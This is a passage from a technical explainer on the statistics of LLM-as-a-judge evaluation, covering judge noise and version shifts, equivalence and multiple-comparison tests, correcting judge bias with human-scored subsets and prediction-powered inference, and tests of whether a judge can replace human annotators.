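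*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated these components for three judges on a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the mean score, wording alone for less than 0.5%, and differences in how the judges responded to wording for 12.4%. These differences matter more for deltas than the effect of wording alone, because a wording's effect cancels out only if it is the same for the judge and the compared model. In the paper's safety and political ideology examples, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included all these sources of variance.

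The formula has no term for the judge's version because an evaluator normally uses only one. The interval therefore applies only to that version.

### How much judges disagree with themselves

Several studies have measured run-to-run noise. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge's three scores matched for 68.6% of 312 outputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more consistent in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), giving 94% of items the same score in all three runs.

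The Haiku test used a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next token each time but doesn't guarantee identical results. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero. When the same comparison was repeated, 21.2% of the outcomes switched among win, loss and tie. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four judges in the same way and found rates of change from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects small calculation differences on the provider's servers but didn't test for the cause.

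Most of this noise cancels in an average. Between Yorke's first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the overall score changed by only 1.2 points out of 100. Noise doesn't cancel in the mean absolute difference or in s, so even a judge compared with its own second run would have a mean absolute difference above zero.

Running the same judge twice gives a useful baseline for agreement between different judges. In Yorke's study, GPT-4.1 agreed with itself at a weighted kappa of 0.763, while agreement between different judges ranged from 0.435 to 0.549. Comparing that range with 1 instead of 0.763 would overstate how much disagreement comes from the choice of judge, because rerunning the same judge also produces some.

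### What repeated calls can't fix

Averaging k calls divides the variance of the run-to-run noise by k but doesn't change the judge's bias. Suppose a judge scores one point too low on average, and its run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Its root-mean-square error is √(1 + 0.64), or 1.28 points, with one call and still 1.00 with 100 calls.

Sunkavalli's essay data show the same limit. It took at most two calls per essay to get reproducible scores from the judges, but on three of the four English sets, averaging the scores did not make them as accurate as a second trained person's.

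*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) took majority votes from repeated calls to one judge. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Its calls mostly repeated the same mistakes. Across the Qwen3 judges, the correlation between errors in repeated votes was at least 0.94.

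Scoring more items makes an average delta more precise but doesn't remove bias. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system truly passes 2 percentage points more tasks. If the judge is 3 percentage points less likely to recognise a good output from the new version, the measured change is −0.25 points.

### When an evaluator replaces the judge

In their main experiment, published in July 2026, Yang and colleagues used different models to judge the same answers. They compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets with reference labels. Accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 61.7% with the next size up, but no MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before. On PandaLM, another dataset, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest, at 76.9% against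 77.9%.

A new score for old answers can therefore come from a more accurate judge, a judge with different biases, or a change in how the software reads its replies. The score alone doesn't show which. For average deltas on the same items,

change in average delta = change in the model's mean − change in the judge's mean

If the judge becomes 0.3 points more lenient and nothing else changes, every compared model's average delta falls by 0.3. A reader following one model over time would think it had become more severe. If all the models shift equally at the same time, that suggests the judge changed.

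Yang and colleagues measured accuracy, which doesn't show how far the scores moved up or down. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured that movement on a fixed pool of machine learning research proposals. The table gives the shifts in units of the scores' standard deviation.

| Old and new judge | Shift in mean score |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (not significant) |
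| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.73 stricter |

Newer judges were not consistently harsher, and the score changes between versions in Sunkavalli's essay scoring also differed in size. Some changes were larger than the difference in mean scores suggests. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each. Adjusting either judge's scores by a constant would not make them comparable with its predecessor's.

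Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls before switching judges, in which both judges score a fixed set of items from the same field. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator shouldn't use it. If the order of the items changes by more than it does between two runs of the same version, the evaluator should rescore the old material or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores changes, an adjustment may be enough, though its uncertainty adds to that of later comparisons. Zhang and Yang chose their thresholds after seeing some of the data, and have tested the diagnosis on only two further pairs of judges.

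### Showing that a difference is small

If the 95% interval for an average delta includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the model and the judge score at the same level, because with few enough items almost any interval includes zero.

To support a claim of agreement, an evaluator can use an equivalence test, which Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*. The evaluator first sets a margin, such as 0.5 points, within which a difference is too small to matter. Two one-sided tests check whether the data rule out a true average delta of −0.5 or lower and one of +0.5 or higher. Both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5.

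There are four possible outcomes. The examples use a standard deviation of 1.5, independent items and a margin of 0.5.

| Items | Average delta | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.2 | −0.22 to +0.62 | −0.15 to +0.55 | Undetermined |
| 300 | +0.1 | −0.07 to +0.27 | −0.04 to +0.24 | Equivalent, with no difference detected |
| 300 | +0.2 | +0.03 to +0.37 | +0.06 to +0.34 | Different from zero, but equivalent |
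| 300 | +0.6 | +0.43 to +0.77 | +0.46 to +0.74 | Different, and not shown to be equivalent |

The margin should depend on how the evaluator will use the scores. If a shift of 0.3 points would change which answers pass, a margin of 0.5 is too wide. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, advises choosing and justifying the margin before seeing the data, because it is always possible to find a wide enough margin afterwards. Zhang and Yang calculated their margins from the data, so they describe them only as limits on how large an effect could be.

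Showing equivalence within a narrow margin takes many items. By Lakens's approximation, if the true average delta is zero, about 77 independent items give an 80% chance of showing that it is within 0.5 points of zero. A margin of 0.2 points requires about 480 items. If each prompt has five answers and their deltas have a correlation of 0.3, both numbers more than double.

Passing the test shows only that the average is close to zero, not that the scores agree item by item.

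### Testing many cells

A comparison of 16 models on 16 targets and four dimensions has 1,024 cells. Even if every true average delta were zero, tests at the 5% level would flag about 51 of them.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.00005 here. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict, because it applies that threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells, which suits a first search for cells to examine more closely.

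Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the conclusions. After Yang and colleagues applied Holm's method to 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges, only two remained significant. Gemma 4 was stricter on Zhang and Yang's test set, with a p-value of about 0.045, but the difference was no longer significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for 11 tests.

All 16 models' deltas for one target and dimension also use the same judge scores. A few unusual judge scores can push all 16 averages in the same direction, so 16 significant results would not be independent findings.

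Repeatedly checking one cell causes a similar problem. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated monitoring a judge against fixed human labels, with a standard 5% test after every new score. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative keeps the overall false-alarm rate below a chosen limit however often someone checks, and it detected a real change of judge version in all 60 runs.

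## Checking and correcting the judge against human scores

The interval around an average delta does not account for the judge's bias, however many items the evaluator scores. To estimate that bias, the evaluator can have people score a random sample of the same items, called a human-scored subset.

### From the judge's scores to people's

If hᵢ is the human score for item i, the judge's score drops out of the sum of two differences:

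(mᵢ − jᵢ) + (jᵢ − hᵢ) = mᵢ − hᵢ

The same holds for averages, so

average delta from people ≈ average delta from the judge + mean of (judge − human) on the subset

Suppose a model has an average delta of +1.0 against the judge. On 100 human-scored items, the judge scores an average of 0.8 points lower than humans, with a standard error of 0.15. The corrected delta is 1.0 − 0.8 = +0.2, so the model that looked one point too lenient actually scores close to humans.

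The 95% interval around +0.2 is at least ±0.3 (1.96 × 0.15), which includes zero. It is slightly wider in practice because the average delta against the judge is also uncertain. If 500 other items give that average a standard error of 0.07, the interval becomes ±0.32. Having the models score thousands more items would barely narrow it, but having humans score 400 items instead of 100 would halve the 0.15 standard error.

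The evaluator could also skip the judge and compare the model's scores directly with human scores on the 100 items. Using the judge is worthwhile only if its scores follow human scores more closely than the model's scores do. For example, if the model's differences from human scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 and the judge's have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.20 for the direct comparison and 0.17 through the judge.

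### A separate correction for each target

Adding the same correction to every model's average delta doesn't change the gaps between models. If models A and B have average deltas of +1.0 and +0.4 on the same items, adding −0.8 gives +0.2 and −0.4, and the gap is still 0.6. The judge's scores cancel out of that gap anyway, as the earlier algebra showed.

When models evaluate themselves, the judge's bias doesn't cancel out of comparisons between them, and applying the same correction to every model can hide differences in that bias. Suppose models X and Y score their own answers, and the human-scored subset has equal numbers of answers from each.

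| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average delta against the judge | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Judge minus human | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| After a common correction of −0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| After a separate correction | −0.2 | +0.6 |

With the common correction, X and Y seem to overrate themselves equally. In fact X slightly underrates itself and Y overrates itself.

Checking this requires human scores for each target. With 100 scored items per target and a standard error of 0.15 for each correction, the difference between two corrections has an interval of ±0.42. That is precise enough to detect the gap of 0.8 in the table, but not a gap of 0.3. Comparing 16 targets would require people to score 1,600 items on every dimension.

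### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above is a simple case of prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method that combines a few expensive labels with many cheap predictions. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, describe it as a change of purpose, from using automatic scores to replace human ones to using them to reduce how many people have to provide. With n human-scored items and N others that only the judge has scored,

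estimated human mean = judge's mean on the N items + mean of (human − judge) on the n items

Subtracting this estimate from the compared model's mean on the N items gives the corrected average delta.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, but a poor judge can make it less precise than the human scores alone. A refinement, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimated human mean = λ × judge's mean on the N items + mean of (human − λ × judge) on the n items

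A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The most precise choice is

λ = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge)]

An evaluator estimates it from the human-scored items. When N is much larger than n, the variance of the estimate falls to (1 − r²) times the variance of an estimate from the human scores alone, where r is the correlation between the human scores and the judge's. The table shows the standard error with 100 human scores and very many judge scores, if both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 2 points.

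| Correlation | Human scores only | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The share of human labels that a judge saves is therefore about r², or 49% in the first row and 16% in the second. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb. The judges of the ENEM essays had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with human scores, so by this rule they would save 22% to 31% of the labels. Tiwari's Llama judge, with a correlation of 0.275, would save about 8%. A constant offset in a judge's scores doesn't reduce the saving, because the method removes the offset.

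Gao and colleagues apply the method to the difference between two systems' human scores. The saving depends on how strongly the judge's score differences between the two systems correlate with people's. A judge can tell good answers from bad ones and still save little when the two systems are similar. A negative correlation also helps, because λ can be negative. On six machine translation datasets, it was generally more efficient to have both systems translate the same texts than different ones.

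The correction also depends on how the evaluator chooses which items humans score. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of PPI to AI evaluation assume that this choice doesn't depend on preferences already observed. If people score only the transcripts that look suspicious, the mean of judge score minus human score reflects only those transcripts, and using it to correct the rest can make the estimate worse.

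The judge's scores can still help to design the sample. An evaluator might draw items at random from each of three groups, those the judge scored low, middling and high, then weight each group by its share of the full set. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample of this kind and adding corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify their full cost.

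### Correcting yes-or-no scores

When scores are only pass or fail, two rates describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a share θ of the answers is good, the judge's pass rate is

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

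Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges, estimating the two rates from a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled.

The judge in an earlier example had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. It gave pass rates of 55% and 83% to targets with 50% and 90% good answers. The formula recovers the true figures:

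(0.55 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.50 and (0.83 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.90

After the correction, a compared model that makes no errors has an average delta of 0 for both targets. Adding a constant could not have achieved this, because the judge was too generous to one target and too harsh on the other.

The correction still works if the calibration set and the new material have different shares of good answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues show that ordinary PPI is biased in that situation. If the error rates depend on something like answer length, they estimate the rates separately for each length group. For scales with more than two levels, they replace the two rates with a table of how often the judge gives each possible score to answers that deserve a given score. Human labels thus supply the information missing from the three-level example where X and Y could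 rank in either order.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies errors in the pass rate, so a one-point error becomes 1.4 points when J is 0.7 and 10 points when J is 0.1. Lee and colleagues tested judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a benchmark based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers. None of the judges was accurate enough on this data for the correction to beat human labels alone.

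### Sharing a calibration between models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) shows that estimating a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and then reusing them can go badly wrong. Evaluators may want to reuse these estimates because they seem to describe the judge rather than the model it scores.

Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro. A judge read each question and the model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the benchmark's answer key. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

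| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Qwen's error rates used for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

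In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen. The uncorrected scores put it behind, and the shared correction put it much further behind, by 33 points. Mistral, the judge, passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. It passed 70% of Gemma's answers overall. With Qwen's error rates, the formula turns that 70% into an estimated accuracy of about 25%, while Gemma's true accuracy was 77%.

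PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models, and correctly put Gemma ahead. It still overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval did not contain the true value. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers, so the judge could barely tell correct ones from wrong ones.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether it differs between them. This check clearly flagged a problem in biology. In mathematics, the difference in J was not statistically significant, but the shared correction still produced a confident and wrong result. The check also requires labels for each model, so it undoes part of the reduction in labelling that a shared correction offers. When J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking the method with the most favourable estimate.

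### A limit on the labels a judge can save

Judges are most tempting where human labels are most expensive, such as in evaluating a new model that may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (ICLR 2025) that no debiasing method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

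The theorem assumes that the true scores are yes or no, and that the judge's verdicts are right at least half of the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. A debiasing method here is any unbiased estimate that uses only the two sets of scores, on randomly chosen items. The theorem holds however many extra items the judge scores.

Dorner and colleagues first prove that no such method is more precise than PPI with the best weight, so each human label is worth at most 1/(1 − r²) labels. They then prove that r² can't exceed 0.5 under these conditions, which makes the maximum 2.

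An example shows why a seemingly accurate judge saves so few human labels. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge assesses both right and wrong answers with 90% accuracy. The judge fails nine of the ten wrong answers, but also nine of the 90 right ones, so half of the answers it fails are right. Here r² is 0.39, and 100 human labels with the judge's help are as useful as 164 without it.

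On MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the maximum factor was usually below 2, often well below. It exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They also report that in earlier applications of PPI to language models, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet but slightly exceeded it for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. These models are old, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the evaluated model, so the same limit applies when a newer judge evaluates a newer model.

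The limit rises when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum factor is 4. A specialised judge, or one given a verified reference answer, might be that accurate. The theorem doesn't cover human scores on a scale from 1 to 10, but the r² rule still applies to them.

Dorner and colleagues also warn against relying on agreement rates. A judge that agrees with the correct labels 90% of the time can still score a model 10 percentage points too high or too low on average. If 90% of a model's answers are good, a judge that passes 90% of all answers at random is right 82% of the time and has no average bias, but using it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

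### Testing whether a judge can replace people

All of these corrections still require people to score part of the material. Some evaluators want to stop collecting human scores once they have checked the judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether they can, in which at least three people and the judge score the same 50 to 100 items.

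The evaluator then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge's score or that person's score is closer to the other people's scores. Suppose three people score an answer 4, 6 and 7, and the judge scores it 6. The judge's score is closer to 6 and 7 than the first person's is, ties with the second person's, and is closer to 4 and 6 than the third person's is. A tie counts for both the judge and the person.

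For each person, a t-test compares the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person with the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. The test allows the judge to fall slightly short because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for multiple tests, the judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

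Six language models took the test on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. The results varied by dimension. On images of skin lesions, for example, all the models tested passed on colour but did poorly on shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetric.

A judge can give scores close to people's scores without distinguishing well between items. On SummEval, a small Mistral model had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores, but did at least as well as a randomly chosen person 62% of the time. GPT-4o had a higher correlation, 0.54, but did at least as well as a randomly chosen person only 48% of the time. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an imbalance in the scores. When most items get the same score, a judge that nearly always gives that score will usually be close to people.

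The same people must score all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a successor that drops this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human scores for each, and replaces one of them with the judge's. The judge passes if the data show that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if human agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) is 0.6, disagreement is 0.4, so agreement must stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

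Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with each model's best prompt. About 100 items were often enough. On one image dataset that also had true labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

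When people disagree a lot, the original test becomes harder to pass because it is unclear who is closest to the others, while the successor becomes easier because its allowance grows with human disagreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass the successor once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using it when agreement is below 0.2. Neither test reports an offset in points, so an evaluator who needs the judge's average delta from people still has to calculate the mean of judge score minus human score.

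### Estimating the judge's bias in a regression

A regression can estimate that offset and show whether it depends on the target. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe such a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. For two targets, X and Y, the model is

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × target + β₃ × grader × target

The grader variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for a person, and the target variable is +1 for X and −1 for Y. φ is a position on an underlying scale. Estimated cutpoints divide this scale into the scores from 1 to 10. Like the Rasch model, this approach allows for unequal steps between scores and for the scale's limits at 1 and 10.

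The difference between the judge and people is 2(β₁ + β₃) for X and 2(β₁ − β₃) for Y. If β₃ is zero, this difference is the same for both targets, so the same correction works for both on this scale. If β₃ is positive, the judge scores X higher relative to Y than people do. The sign of β₂ shows which target scores higher, averaged over both kinds of grader. Further terms can test whether the judge favours long answers or disagrees with people on particular items.

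The framework is Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a range of plausible values. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating the judge and people as equivalent if the whole range for the difference between them lies within a small region around zero, such as −0.18 to +0.18 in log-odds. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a summary for a wider audience, explains that researchers can use the framework to check the judge and answer their original research question at the same time.

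All the worked examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how large these biases are in real judges. The regression also needs human scores for both targets, because without them it can't separate β₃ from a real difference in quality between X and Y.

### Pooled scores and held-out people

Researchers often pool several people's scores into a mean or median, then compare the judge's agreement with this pooled score to people's agreement with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this comparison favours the judge. Pooling removes much of the noise in individual scores, so any scorer, human or model, agrees better with a pooled score than with a single person's.

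For a fairer comparison, they leave out each person in turn and measure how well that person agrees with the median of the rest. The table gives results for commit messages (descriptions of code changes) and for code readability, again as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Material | Judge | Judge and pooled score | People with one another | Held-out person and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages: what changed | GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
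| Commit messages: why it changed | GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The half of these "why" scores with most disagreement | GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Readability | Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

With the held-out person as the baseline, the judge is slightly behind in two of the last three rows, and its lead in the third, on the disputed messages, is not statistically significant. The judge seems better than people in all three rows only when a different baseline is used.

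Selecting only disputed items also distorts the comparison. On code summaries whose content people disagreed about, GPT-4-turbo beat the held-out person by 0.43. He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the other two people disagreed. That person also led, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. So the judge's lead doesn't show that it was better than people at settling disputes.

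When He and colleagues included all the items, the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were still significantly below the held-out person on every quality. Two methods that combine several AI agents matched people on readability.

The same baseline works for average deltas. An evaluator can calculate each person's average difference from the others and check whether the judge's average difference falls within that range. If individual people score up to 0.5 points above or below the human mean, a judge that scores 0.3 points below it is within the normal range. On Sunkavalli's English essays, by contrast, two trained people differed by at most 1% of the scale's range, while four judges differed from them by 1% to 36%.

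### When people disagree or are wrong

One objection is that human scores are not ground truth either. How much this matters depends on whether people's errors are random or shared.

Random errors in the human scores make the correction less precise but don't bias it. In the example with 100 items, the differences between judge and human had a standard deviation of 1.5, so their variance was 2.25. Suppose noise in individual human scores accounts for 1.0 of that variance. An evaluator who can collect 300 human scores could have three people score each of 100 items, for a standard error of 0.13, or have one person score each of 300 items, for a standard error of 0.09. The second design estimates the average difference more precisely, but it can't show how much people disagree about the same item. In either design, several people should share the scoring, because a single scorer's severity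 would affect every item.

Errors that the judge shares with people remain after the correction. If people overrate confident answers by 0.3 points, the corrected average delta is off by 0.3, and collecting more human scores makes the estimate more precise without removing that error. Dorner and colleagues point out that poorly instructed crowd workers need correcting against better labels, just as LLM judges do. On factual questions, a verified answer is a better reference than a person's impression, particularly where the judge is unreliable because it can't answer the question itself.

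Sometimes people disagree because they have different views, not because some of them are mistaken. The mean of their scores may then be one that nobody would give. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that followed the views of a larger group often passed their test, while one that followed a smaller group rarely did. Passing therefore doesn't show that a judge represents everyone. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the judge separately within each group, which requires at least three scores per item from every group.

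Heavy disagreement can also point to a fault in the task. Calderon and colleagues mention unclear guidelines and unsuitable annotators as possible causes, and neither problem goes away when a language model is used for the scoring. For disputed items, He and colleagues recommend reporting the results separately and keeping human review.

An evaluator can use human scores to measure how much a judge's or compared model's scores differ from those of a particular group of people using a particular rubric. That is enough for predicting how those people would score an answer. But human scores can also be wrong about whether an answer is true or safe, so an evaluator who wants to know that needs to check them too.
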